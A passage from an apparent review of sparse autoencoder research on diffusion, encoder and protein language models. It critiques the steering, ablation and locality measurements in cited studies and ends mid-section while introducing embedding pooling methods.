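In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) also trained TopK SAEs across evenly distributed masking rates, because they found that activations shift with the rate. Their study covers Dream, LLaDA and two much smaller diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD, with 124 million parameters each. An SAE trained only on lightly masked text would work poorly in the early steps of generation, when almost all the text is still masked. SAEs for BERT need less variation in masking rate, because BERT's training always masks about the same share of the text.

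*DLM-Scope* uses automated interpretability scoring to test whether the resulting latents in Dream are readable, with a judge model classifying 14 samples for each latent. A latent for the letters "ht" scored 100% and one for the Internet of Things scored 93%. One described as responding to the letter "e" scored 29%, because the judge picked all 14 samples and only four were right.

A judge can score fairly high on this scale without identifying any active samples. A latent for single-letter variables in mathematical notation scored 71%, and it was also active in four of the 14 samples. A judge that answered "none" would have been right about the other 10 and scored the same 71%. These examples suggest that SAEs on a diffusion model find the usual mixture of clear and doubtful latents, but they don't show whether the mixture is better or worse than in Qwen.

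### When splicing lowers the loss

To test fidelity, the researchers spliced each SAE into its model and measured the change in loss, using masked-token loss for the diffusion models. Allowing more active latents usually brought the change closer to zero, and deep layers needed more of them than shallow ones, as one would expect. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, however, splicing in a very sparse SAE lowered the loss, an effect that was absent or much weaker in the decoder models.

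An SAE should reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes, so a lower loss is not necessarily a success. For example, a normal loss of 2.0, a spliced loss of 1.9 and a zeroed loss of 10 would give a loss-recovered score of 1.01, above the supposed maximum of 1. The improvement faded as the SAE was allowed more latents and reconstructed the activations more accurately, so it must come from what the sparse reconstruction leaves out.

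One possible explanation is that diffusion models learn from damaged text and so tolerate damaged activations. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found some support for this without using SAEs. They set the smallest values inside the feed-forward layers to zero and measured the largest share they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy. On three tasks, LLaDA tolerated this slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers link to LLaDA's denoising training.

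Tolerance explains why splicing might do little harm, but it doesn't explain why splicing would help. A useful control would add random error of the same size as the SAE's reconstruction error. If that also lowered the loss, the effect would not depend on the dictionary. Reporting the change separately for each masking rate t would help too. The loss weights each masked token by 1/t, so a token in a text with 10% masked counts nine times as much as one in a text with 90% masked, and the average could hide opposite effects at low and high rates. BERT would be another good test because it learns from masked text without learning to generate.

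*DLM-Scope* calculates explained variance by dividing the reconstruction error by the vectors' squared length, not by their variation around the average. As with BERT's outliers, this inflates the score when the vectors have a lot in common, as those at masked positions do in the lowest layers. A high score at Dream's masked positions is therefore not comparable with an equally high score for Qwen.

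### Steering over many steps

The most striking claim in *DLM-Scope* is that latents from diffusion models often steer better than latents from decoder models. The researchers began with neutral openings such as "Once upon a time," and had each model write 30 tokens with and without steering. They measured the gain in the intended concept, C, and the relative reduction in perplexity, P, which is negative if the steered text becomes less predictable. The overall score is

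S = C + 0.3P

The table gives the scores for SAEs with 80 active latents.

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, visible-position SAE | Dream, masked-position SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream had a better combined score than Qwen at layers 1 and 5 because Qwen's perplexity rose by 39% and 34% in those layers. Qwen's concept gain was slightly larger at both layers; at layer 1 it was 0.16, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for Dream's two SAEs. At layer 14, Qwen had the best score of the three. Dream achieved clearly larger concept gains only in the two deepest layers, and at layer 23 only with the masked-position SAE.

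*DLM-Scope* describes the advantage in deep layers as typically two to ten times. The scores for the Qwen pair do not clearly show this. At layer 23, Dream's scores are 1.1 and 1.6 times Qwen's, and at layer 27 Qwen's score is below zero, so the ratio is meaningless. The LLaDA and Llama pair fits better. At layer 26, LLaDA scored 0.20 and 0.17, and Llama scored 0.04. At layer 1, Llama scored −2.29, which implies that its perplexity rose about ninefold. A steering strength that degrades the text this much is a poor basis for comparing models.

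The two models also receive very different amounts of steering. Qwen computes each new token once. Dream recomputes every position in each of 30 steps, and the researchers steered all positions at every step, so a 30-token answer involves about 900 steered vectors in Dream and 30 in Qwen. The additions do not accumulate in one activation, because each step starts again from the tokens. But Dream has many opportunities to produce a word related to the concept at whichever position suits it best, while Qwen can only produce it at the next position. The steering strengths may also differ. The main text describes the same range for both models, but the appendix lists 2.0 for Qwen and values up to 3.0 for Dream.

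Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of fluency, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Steering with the visible-position SAE at layer 27 reduced perplexity by 18%, which could reflect better writing or more repetition. These results show that SAE directions can steer a model with two-way attention, but they are weak evidence that its features are cleaner, because the way the model generates text could explain much of the difference.

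Zhou and colleagues found that steering diffusion models at every step degrades the text, and that concentrating on the steps where an attribute forms gives a better balance. They tracked the relevant latents through generation. In MDLM, topic latents reached half of their final growth after 2% of the steps, when almost all of the text was still masked, and sentiment latents after 23%. In LLaDA, topic latents grew more gradually. In Dream, all of the growth came in the last quarter of the steps, which they attribute to the model's origin as a decoder. Dream and LLaDA both attend in two directions, so attention direction can't explain the difference between them.

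### Later context and the training objective

In a decoder model, the latents at a token never change after the model has processed it, but in Dream, a diffusion model with two-way attention, they can change whenever the model fills another position. *DLM-Scope* tracks these changes on 800 school mathematics problems, with one token filled at each of 128 steps. The latents in deep layers kept changing after their token was final, especially when the model filled its most confident positions first. The strongest latent at each position was mostly stable, so the new context mainly affected the weaker ones.

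This fits the expectation that an encoder model's latents can use later words, but it doesn't test it properly, because the newly filled tokens could be on either side and the tracking did not involve word senses. The researchers also note that the model solved more problems with the orders in which the latents changed more, at 56% and 59%, compared with 8% when it filled positions at random. Three orders are too few to conclude that the changing latents helped, since choosing confident positions could improve accuracy and alter the latents independently.

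Zhou and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the training objective, because the two models they compare, MDLM and SEDD, have the same bidirectional architecture and training data. MDLM predicts masked tokens, while SEDD learns how much more probable one token is than another. The researchers selected latents that distinguish positive from negative reviews, formal from informal writing, and sports from business news. In the layer they compared, SEDD's latents carried 2.1 times as much total signal as MDLM's for sentiment and 3.4 times as much for formality, but 0.8 times as much for topic. SEDD also spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many latents.

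The objective can therefore change what a dictionary recovers even when the attention mask stays the same. Zhou and colleagues call the objective the dominant factor because feature directions from MDLM and SEDD had an average similarity of 0.08, compared with 0.23 for MDLM and Dream. That conclusion is less secure because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, and these models also have vectors of different lengths, so the similarities depend heavily on how researchers map the directions into a common space. The study also includes no decoder model, so it does not show how large the objective's effect is compared with that of attention direction.

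### Removing concepts from encoder and decoder models

Garg and colleagues asked whether the concepts that a dictionary finds matter for classification. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on three tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, toxic comments (the Jigsaw data set) and news topics (AG News). Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-3B received a prompt but no fine-tuning. The test has four steps:

1. Find the token that contributed most to the model's answer.
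2. Run the SAE on that token's vector and take the 10 most active latents.
3. Remove the directions of these latents from a vector for the whole text, which is [CLS] in BERT and RoBERTa and the average over tokens in Llama and Qwen.
4. Measure the accuracy of a small classifier that learned from the unaltered vectors.

The removal is an orthogonal projection. If u₁, …, u₁₀ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as the 10 SAE directions, the altered vector is

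x′ = x − Σⱼ (x · uⱼ)uⱼ

The same experiment also tests a discrete codebook as an alternative to the SAE. The codebook contains 400 vectors and assigns each token to the nearest one, so each token has a single concept rather than the several an SAE gives it. A small transformer then uses the assigned vectors and information from the original layer to predict the activations of a higher layer. For this method, step 3 removes only the assigned vector. The table gives the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

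| Task and method | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single-layer SAE | 74.7 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Film reviews, codebook | 93.2 | 35.6 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| Jigsaw, single-layer SAE | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Jigsaw, codebook | 32.8 | 18.0 | 5.9 | 30.1 |
| AG News, single-layer SAE | 81.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AG News, codebook | 86.4 | 13.0 | 1.6 | 15.1 |

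Even at face value, SAEs did not consistently work better on encoder models. The SAE had no effect on any model for toxic comments, and for film reviews BERT's result was much closer to those of the decoder models than to RoBERTa's.

Removing a single codebook vector reduced Qwen's accuracy by 30% on both film reviews and toxic comments. The decoder model's text vectors therefore contain directions whose removal hurts the classifier, so a lack of such directions can't explain the zeros. The SAE procedure failed to find them.

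### What the accuracy drops measure

On film reviews, the SAE ablation reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 87.8% to 22.2%, and the codebook reduced it to 5.9%. There are two classes, so a classifier with no information should score about 50%. An accuracy of 5.9% means the classifier still has the information but gets almost every answer backwards.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate of a vector be something all reviews share and the second be sentiment. A positive review has the vector (1, 1), and its most important token belongs to the concept (1, 2), which expresses sentiment more strongly. Removing the concept's direction gives

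(1, 1) − (3/5)(1, 2) = (0.4, −0.2)

The sentiment coordinate is now negative. For a negative review with (1, −1) and the concept (1, −2), the same operation gives (0.4, 0.2), so the sentiment coordinate changes sign for both reviews. These reversals are systematic because the procedure chooses the direction separately for each text. A larger drop in accuracy therefore does not indicate a better concept, because erasing sentiment completely would only reduce accuracy to 50%.

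Some of the damage is also not specific to the concept removed. When Garg and colleagues removed the correct codebook vector, RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News fell from 72.8% to 9.9%. Removing vectors that belonged to other tokens lowered it to 28.6%, about 70% of the same drop. For Qwen on AG News, removing the wrong vectors did more damage than removing the correct one. Garg and colleagues ran this control only for the codebook. They compared the SAE ablation, which removes 10 directions, only with the removal of one random direction.

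RoBERTa's text vectors seem to be fragile in general. Removing one random direction out of 768 reduced its accuracy on film reviews from 87.8% to 81.9%, while BERT's accuracy barely changed. This may partly explain why RoBERTa has the largest drops.

### Confounds between the two groups

The models in this comparison differ in several ways besides attention direction that could produce a gap. One is vector size. Ten directions are 1.3% of the 768 dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa, but only 0.24% of the 4,096 in Llama 2. Garg and colleagues also tested another version of their SAE, which predicts a higher layer from a lower one. With that version, removing only one direction, or 0.13% of the space, still reduced accuracy on AG News to 38% in RoBERTa and 31% in BERT, while Llama and Qwen stayed at about 90% even with 10 directions removed. The share of the space removed therefore can't explain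 the gap by itself.

Fine-tuning is a more likely explanation. It trains BERT and RoBERTa to gather the evidence for a class in the [CLS] vector, which the test alters. Llama and Qwen had no such training, and averaging their token vectors spreads the evidence over the whole text. If a latent is active at one token in a 200-token review, its contribution to the average is 1/200 of its contribution at that token. Removing its direction may therefore have little effect unless many other tokens share that direction.

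The encoder models' dictionaries also have 32 times as many latents as dimensions, compared with 16 times for the decoder models, and their L1 penalty is almost 10 times as strong. If the decoder models' SAEs were less sparse as a result, their 10 strongest latents would account for less of the activation. Too little training data could also be a problem. For AG News, the Llama 2 SAE has 65,536 latents and 16,000 training articles, or about four latents per article. By comparison, each SAE in *DLM-Scope* has about 16,000 latents and was trained on 150 million tokens.

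Garg and colleagues repeated the test on the decoder models with a TopK sparse dictionary modelled on Llama Scope, an existing set of SAEs for Llama, with 32 active latents per token. Qwen's accuracy on toxic comments then fell by 16.4% instead of 0.3%, while the other five drops stayed between −1.5% and 1.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that sparse methods have a general weakness on decoder models, but at least one of the near-zero results depended on the choice of dictionary.

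Their method of removing a latent is also unusual. They use the SAE's encoder weights, which determine when the latent activates, rather than the dictionary direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. This makes sense for the version that predicts a higher layer, because its dictionary directions belong to that layer. For the single-layer SAE, both sets of directions belong to the same layer, and subtracting the latent's own contribution would have been a more direct test.

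The experiment shows that sparse directions from fine-tuned encoder models can have a large effect on a classifier. It does not support the claim that SAEs work better on encoder models in general. Fine-tuning an Ettin pair on one task and testing both models with the same pooling and dictionary settings would remove most of these differences.

### Latents in fine-tuned classifiers

Kerrigan and colleagues show more clearly what an SAE finds in a fine-tuned encoder, though they don't compare it with a decoder. Their BERT-base model classifies the same kind of news articles, and many of its latents respond to narrow topics. One is active on the Nintendo Wii and DS, one on hostages, one on the first number in a sports score, and one on emotions in financial news, such as investors' fears.

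The descriptions fit best when a latent's activation is high. One latent's strongest examples all concern nuclear weapons, but at lower values it is also active on troops, threats and international conflict in general. Another is most active on the Space Shuttle, and less so on other spacecraft, the USS Enterprise, and "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. BERT can use the words on both sides to tell these meanings apart, but the latent still partly depends on the word itself, like the factor for "light" in the earlier sparse coding of BERT. Research on decoder models has also found that low activations are noisier, so two-way attention does not seem to remove the problem.

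The tool can rank latents by the classifier's errors because every article has a ground-truth label. For example, a researcher can find the latents most associated with technology articles that the model mistook for business news. Some pilot study participants found latents with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. They suspected that the labels might be wrong but could not check this from the tool's short snippets.

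It is unclear whether BERT had these latents before fine-tuning. News articles about consoles and hostages would probably produce such latents in any language model, while the link to the four labels must come from the classifier's training. Training SAEs on BERT before and after fine-tuning would help separate the two. *DLM-Scope* does this for Dream and its instruction-tuned version. An SAE from the original model worked almost as well on the tuned model as one trained on it directly, except at layer 27, the deepest layer tested. If BERT behaves similarly, an SAE from a middle layer would mostly show what the model learned in pre-training, and the effects of fine-tuning would be easiest to find near the top.

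## Evidence from protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A protein language model learns from these chains much as BERT or GPT-2 learns from sentences. Much of the SAE research on encoder models is on protein language models, particularly ESM-2.

Protein language models avoid some of the mismatches that complicate comparisons between BERT and Llama. The encoder ESM-2 and the decoder RITA both use one token per amino acid, so researchers can compare them position by position. Protein encoders and decoders also exist at broadly similar sizes, although published comparisons do not always use models of similar size. In *ProtLingo* (2026), for example, RITA XL is the only decoder among the six baseline models and also the largest.

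Protein databases provide labels that text lacks. Swiss-Prot, a manually curated database, marks binding sites, active sites and domains (parts of a chain with their own structure or function). Many of these labels apply to individual residues, the amino acids in a chain. The AlphaFold database adds predicted structures.

### Structural and sequential locality

Residues far apart in the chain can touch in the folded protein. A latent has sequential locality if it tends to be active on residues close together along the chain, and structural locality if it tends to be active on residues close together in space.

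Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, measure sequential and structural locality around the residue where a latent is most active. They average the latent's values up to two positions away in either direction for sequential locality, and on residues within 6 ångströms for structural locality. They then compare both averages with those from shuffled activations.

For example, suppose a chemical bond links residues 30 and 95, and the only residues within 6 Å of residue 30 are 29, 31 and 95. Two latents peak at residue 30. The averages below leave out the peak.

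| Latent | Other active residues | Sequential average | Structural average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonded pair | 95 (value 0.9) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Short stretch | 28, 29, 31 and 32 (value 0.8 each) | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The short-stretch latent has the higher structural average even though it ignores the bond, because neighbours in the chain are about 3.8 Å apart and so are always neighbours in space. Simon and Zou therefore look at the ratio of the structural effect to the sequential effect. A comparison between models needs a similar control.

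The causal mask should weaken structural locality in a decoder model. In the example, the model's vector at residue 30 cannot depend on residue 95. But the start of a chain often indicates the protein's family, so the model can still predict at residue 30 that a partner will follow. Some structural locality should therefore remain.

### ESM-2, RITA and the two halves of ProtT5

*Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families*, presented at ICML 2026, tests this with TopK SAEs. It covers ESM-2, RITA and ProtT5, a protein version of T5 whose encoder and decoder it analyses separately. The SAEs are placed at nine matched relative depths, so layer 12 of a 24-layer model corresponds to layer 18 of a 36-layer model.

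| Model | Role or objective | What the vector at residue i can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Predicts masked residues | The whole protein |
| RITA | Predicts the next residue | The first i residues |
| ProtT5 encoder | Processes the input | The whole input |
| ProtT5 decoder | Generates the output | Earlier output, plus the whole input through the encoder |

ESM-2's latents had stronger structural locality than RITA's at all nine depths. The direction of this difference was the same across different settings of the measure, on held-out proteins, and with SAEs trained from different starting weights, but these checks do not establish its size. The models did not differ as robustly in sequential locality, so ESM-2's stronger structural locality probably does not come from latents simply being active on longer stretches of the chain.

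In ProtT5, the encoder and decoder cross over in structural locality at about 42% depth, around layer 10 of 24. The paper's suggested explanation is that the decoder takes in context from the encoder, but this context then fades because the decoder has to predict the next residue. The decoder would then have higher structural locality before the crossover, and the encoder after it. The 42% figure is an estimate between two of the nine depths measured.

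Unlike in RITA, a vector in the ProtT5 decoder can reflect later residues despite the causal mask, such as residue 95 at position 30, if the encoder has processed the same protein. A loss of structural locality in the decoder's upper layers would therefore point to the training objective more than to the mask. This evidence would still be only suggestive, because the encoder and decoder also differ in their inputs and functions.

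The study also found a measurement problem with ProtGPT2, a decoder model whose tokenizer merges common strings of amino acids into longer tokens. To compare it with the other models, researchers normally give every residue in a token the same latent value. If 12 residues form three tokens of four, 9 of the 11 pairs of neighbouring residues lie within a single token and have identical values, whatever the model has learned. ProtGPT2 at first showed a large effect on sequential locality, but it reversed once the analysis controlled for pairs within a token. The main comparison therefore uses only models with one token per residue.

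ESM-2 and RITA differ in attention mask, objective, training data and other design choices, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Kong and colleagues found with Dream and Qwen that two models at the same relative depth may not have reached the same stage of a computation. That matters less here because ESM-2 was ahead of RITA at every depth.

Testing CARP-640M, a baseline in *ProtLingo*, could also narrow the explanation a little. It learns by masked prediction but uses convolutions instead of attention, combining each residue with others in a window around it. If its latents had as much structural locality as ESM-2's, attention would not be necessary for the effect. Separating the effect of the attention mask from that of the training objective would require something like a protein version of the Ettin suite, including its converted models.

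### Matching latents to annotations

Simon and Zou trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, and compared the latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. The latents are often much narrower than the concepts. For example, one is active on just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. It had no false positives on the 45 test proteins, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled residues.

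To avoid penalising such latents, Simon and Zou changed how they calculate recall:

precision = active residues inside the concept / all active residues

recall = domains with at least one active residue / all domains

The recombinase latent then has a recall of 1, and its F1 score rises from about 0.02 to 1. This is reasonable for testing whether a latent reliably signals a domain, but it doesn't show that the latent marks where the domain begins and ends.

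Up to 2,548 SAE latents per layer matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons per layer did so, covering up to 15 concepts. Counting matches favors the SAE because it has 32 times as many latents as the layer has neurons. At these maximums, a quarter of the latents matched a concept, compared with a seventh of the neurons. The number of distinct concepts is a fairer measure, and the SAE still leads by almost ten to one. However, the "neurons" are coordinates of ESM-2's layer outputs, and there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. Shuffling ESM-2's weights left no latents that matched biological concepts, so the matches depend on what the model learned.

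Some apparent mistakes were missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. For example, one latent marks a conserved position in the Nudix box, a short sequence motif. It was highly active on a protein that lacks this label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists the motif there. Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 latents and use the descriptions to predict each latent's highest activation in new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. This tests whether a description identifies the right proteins, but not whether it identifies the right residues within them.

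Other groups have found similar latents in larger ESM-2 models. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mix of generic latents and ones specific to a single protein family. Simple classifiers trained on the latents recovered known sequence patterns that affect a protein's heat stability and its location in the cell. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to vectors that represent whole proteins.

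SAEs seem to match more concepts in larger protein language models, although the best evidence comes from a comparison whose SAE settings suited the larger model better. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on two sizes of ESM-2. They matched 233 of 476 concepts in the 3-billion-parameter model, but only 95 with a TopK SAE and 72 with a Matryoshka SAE in the 8-million-parameter model. They allowed 100 active latents in both models, which is sparse relative to the larger model's 2,560 dimensions but hardly sparse relative to the smaller model's 320. Simon and Zou found 143 concepts in the same small model, so unsuitable SAE settings may account for part of the gap.

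Database labels also miss many patterns. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) used the shape of the protein's backbone in a window of 21 residues to predict where each latent is active. At layer 4 of the smallest ESM-2, these predictions beat chance for 93% of latents, compared with 61% for residue-level database labels. Beating chance is a weak standard, because a latent is typically active on about 1% of a protein's residues and the test detects even weak associations. The predictor also receives amino-acid composition, so the result does not isolate the effect of shape.

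*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares SAE latents with laboratory measurements of how mutations that change one amino acid affect protein function. Proteins lost more function in experiments when the mutation silenced a latent for a functional concept at more positions. The SAEs were not trained on the experimental results, so the measurements provide an independent check.

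### When a single neuron does better

A November 2026 comparison seems to contradict the results from *InterPLM*. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) looked for the single unit that best identifies each of 110 Swiss-Prot concepts. They selected each unit on half of the proteins and tested it on the other half. They also used 10 whole-protein properties, such as charge.

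The candidates included Simon and Zou's SAE latents, ESM-2's feed-forward neurons and its residual stream coordinates. They also included units from a generative latent prior, a diffusion model that learns the distribution of ESM-2's activations without assuming sparsity. The table gives the average scores for two sizes of ESM-2.

| Unit | Concepts, 8M (AUC) | Concepts, 650M (AUC) | Properties, 8M (correlation) | Properties, 650M (correlation) |
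|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| Feed-forward neuron | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Residual stream coordinate | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.478 | 0.373 |
| Unit of the diffusion model | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.555 |

Feed-forward neurons scored higher than latents on concepts in the small model. In the larger model, latents scored higher than the neurons and tied with residual stream coordinates. Latents scored higher than both on whole-protein properties. Most of these differences are small, and the significance tests cover only the diffusion model's lead over the others.

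AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen residue inside a concept has a higher value than one outside it, with ties counting half. This measure treats narrow latents very differently from Simon and Zou's. If the recombinase latent is active on 1.1% of the domain's residues and zero everywhere else, its AUC is

0.011 + 0.989 / 2 ≈ 0.51

This is barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, although the same latent has a perfect F1 score under Simon and Zou's definition. A neuron that is only slightly more active throughout the domain than outside it would score much higher. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a latent can reliably indicate a concept without activating everywhere the concept is present.

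Hinjos and Urcelay's follow-up supports this reading. In the small model, the diffusion model's best unit beat the best latent on 104 concepts, but a classifier using up to 20 latents matched that unit on 94 of them. In the larger model, the classifier matched the best unit on 101 of 105 such concepts. The dictionary usually contains the information but spreads it over several latents, which is still a practical drawback for anyone who wants one latent per concept.

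### Splicing into ESM-2 and ESMFold

Parsan and colleagues replaced the layer 18 activations of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 with SAE reconstructions and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. With fewer than 10 active latents per residue, the loss rose by about 2.5 to 3.0. Guessing evenly among 20 amino acids gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the reconstructions can have kept almost no useful information. With more than 100 active latents, the rise was close to zero for TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. As with BERT, this loss measurement is most informative at masked positions.

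Proteins allow another test that has no exact equivalent in text. ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from the vectors of this ESM-2 model. It normally combines vectors from all the layers, so Parsan and colleagues first kept only those from the last, layer 36, and then replaced them with the SAE's reconstruction. They measured the typical distance between corresponding atoms (root-mean-square deviation) for 17 proteins from a public structure prediction contest.

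| Structures compared | Distance (Å) |
|---|---|
| Experiment and normal ESMFold | 3.1 ± 2.5 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with only layer 36 | 2.9 ± 2.1 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with the SAE's reconstruction | 3.2 ± 2.6 |
| Experiment and ESMFold without ESM-2's vectors | 15.1 ± 5.9 |
| ESMFold with only layer 36 and with the reconstruction | 3.1 ± 4.4 |

Removing the other layers did no harm, probably because ESMFold barely uses them. ESMFold's learned mixture of layers gives the last layer a weight of 0.90 (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Structure, Not Sequence*).

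The reconstruction preserved average accuracy, but the last row of the table shows a spread in distances larger than the average. Since distances can't be negative, this means that a few proteins changed a great deal while most changed little. Seventeen proteins are too few to tell which kinds are at risk of large changes.

ESMFold also computes much of the geometry itself, so its success does not mean that ESM-2's vectors contain the folded shape. Liu and colleagues trained SAEs inside ESMFold's folding module, which keeps one vector for each residue and another for each pair of residues. Adding the SAE latents to a classifier that already had ESM-2's vectors raised the AUC by 0.318 for predicting whether two residues touch. Properties of single residues were already available from ESM-2's vectors.

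ESM-2 represents contacts largely in its attention patterns. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) predicts contacts by averaging a few attention heads in five encoder and encoder-decoder models. An SAE trained on single-residue vectors has no direct access to those patterns, so it can find a latent that is active on both ends of a contact, but not one that represents which residues touch each other.

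### Latents behind a contact prediction

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) tested which latents ESM-2 needs to predict contacts between two distant parts of a protein. They masked much of the chain and chose two proteins whose contact prediction improves abruptly as more residues are revealed. In the enzyme MetXA, revealing residues 133 and 363 raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, revealing four residues raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

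The researchers then ran ESM-2 on the version with more visible residues while resetting latents to their values from the other version. Keeping the original values of 2,401 combinations of latent and position was enough to preserve 70% of the score for MetXA, and 1,801 were enough for TOP2. These are 0.022% and 0.015% of all combinations, but the percentages make the mechanism look smaller than it is. Most latents in a sparse dictionary are zero at a given position in both versions, so resetting them changes nothing. A percentage of only the combinations whose values differ would be more informative.

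Many of the important latents in layer 4 respond to short motifs. One is active two positions before an isoleucine. At residue 131 of MetXA, it activates only when the isoleucine at residue 133 is visible, a dependence on a later residue that a latent in RITA could not have.

Compared with the changing latents in Dream, this is much more direct evidence that SAE latents in an encoder model use later tokens. This use of later tokens also affects the prediction. At layer 4, removing the latents for motifs that include a newly revealed residue eliminated 23% of the score that the layer's latents had to account for.

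In layers 8 and 12, many of the important latents respond to particular protein domains. Nainani and colleagues tested 23 of these latents on a large set of proteins, and 18 identified their domain with an AUC of at least 0.95. Blocking the paths from the motif latents to the domain latents confirmed that the domain latents depend on them.

The claim that the model recognises the right domain is less well supported. At layer 8 in MetXA, latents for its own domain accounted for about 10% of the score at stake, while latents for other domains accounted for 38%. The researchers suggest that ESM-2 compares related folds, but labels based on the strongest examples may instead be too narrow. The SAE also missed some information relevant to contact prediction. At layer 8 in TOP2, the reconstruction error alone was enough for a score of 0.59, just below the 70% threshold of 0.6. The two proteins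 were deliberately chosen as unusual cases, so other contact predictions may work differently.

Steering experiments show that latents can influence ESM-2's predictions, but a latent that recognises a pattern does not necessarily produce it when strengthened. Simon and Zou strengthened latents for glycine repeating at every third position. They did this at a single glycine, and the probability of glycine rose at a masked position three residues later. Strengthening general glycine latents had no such effect. A decoder model could also carry an effect forward like this, so masking a position before the steered residue would be a better test of two-way attention.

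Parsan and colleagues steered a latent related to water-repelling residues, which increased the exposed surface of ESMFold's predicted myoglobin by 31.5% without changing the input sequence. They acknowledge that simpler methods might achieve the same result. Hinjos and Urcelay had less success generating new sequences. Their best detector of zinc fingers had an F1 score of 0.907, yet steering with it never produced a zinc finger. Only helices improved consistently. They point out that a helix depends mostly on nearby residues, while the other structures need distant residues to fit together, which is harder to achieve by editing one position at a time.

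### Adding structure to the input

ESM-3 accepts tokens that describe a protein's structure as well as its sequence. In *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, Steenwyk compared SAEs on a 1.4-billion-parameter ESM-3 and the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. Both models use bidirectional attention, so the comparison concerns their inputs rather than attention direction.

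Seventy-eight percent of the features the SAEs learned had a counterpart in the other model, compared with 14% by chance. The features that respond most to structure tokens matched ESM-2's more closely (correlation of 0.54) than those that don't respond to structure (0.45). They also had more links to known biological functions. Structure tokens therefore seem to strengthen features that a model can already learn from sequence alone.

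The models also differ in size and training, so structure tokens may not explain the remaining 22%. Part of it could also come from the SAEs, since two dictionaries trained on the same model do not fully overlap. Adding RITA to the comparison would help explain the difference in structural locality. If ESM-2 shared far more features with ESM-3 than with RITA, even though ESM-3 takes different input, then attention direction and training objective would become more likely explanations.

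### From proteins to text

The latent that depends on a later isoleucine requires only two-way attention and training that rewards using it. Text encoders have both, so they should have similar latents, such as one that is active on "New" only when "York" follows.

Structural locality depends on folding, and its closest equivalent in text is probably grammar. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", "keys" and "are" are grammatically linked although they are five words apart. A researcher could test whether latents in both models of an Ettin pair tend to be active on linked words that are not adjacent. The encoder should have an advantage, but perhaps a smaller one than ESM-2's. People write for readers who start at the beginning, so earlier words often supply the context that later ones need. A protein's folded shape depends on the whole chain, and either residue in a contact can be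 informative about the other.

Latents for protein families may not carry over well to text models either. Evolution has produced many variants of the same protein chain, so it helps a model to learn the family as a template. Ordinary text has fewer templates, although legal boilerplate comes close, as do the biographies that activated one of the BERT factors in Yun and colleagues' work.

The measurement problems do carry over to text models. A word-by-word comparison of BERT and Llama requires a rule for words that one tokenizer splits and the other keeps whole, and copying a token's value to everything inside it could create false patterns, as it did in ProtGPT2. A narrow latent in a text model would also look excellent or useless depending on whether the test measures how well it signals a topic or whether it marks every word belonging to that topic.

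Researchers could also adapt the ESMFold test to search engines and classifiers, many of which take an encoder model's vectors as input, as ESMFold does. They could replace those vectors with an SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the search results or classifications change.

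## Sparse features of sentence and document embeddings

Search engines and classifiers often represent a whole text as a single vector, called an embedding, and compare texts by comparing their embeddings. Encoder models led this field for years, but Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that developers now build most general-purpose embedding models on large language models. Many of these start as decoder models, which some developers switch to two-way attention. An SAE trained on embeddings therefore provides evidence about encoder models only if an encoder produced the embeddings.

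### How a text becomes one vector

An embedding model computes a vector for each token, h₁ to hₙ, and then pools them into a single vector e. The usual methods are:

special token: e = h_[CLS]

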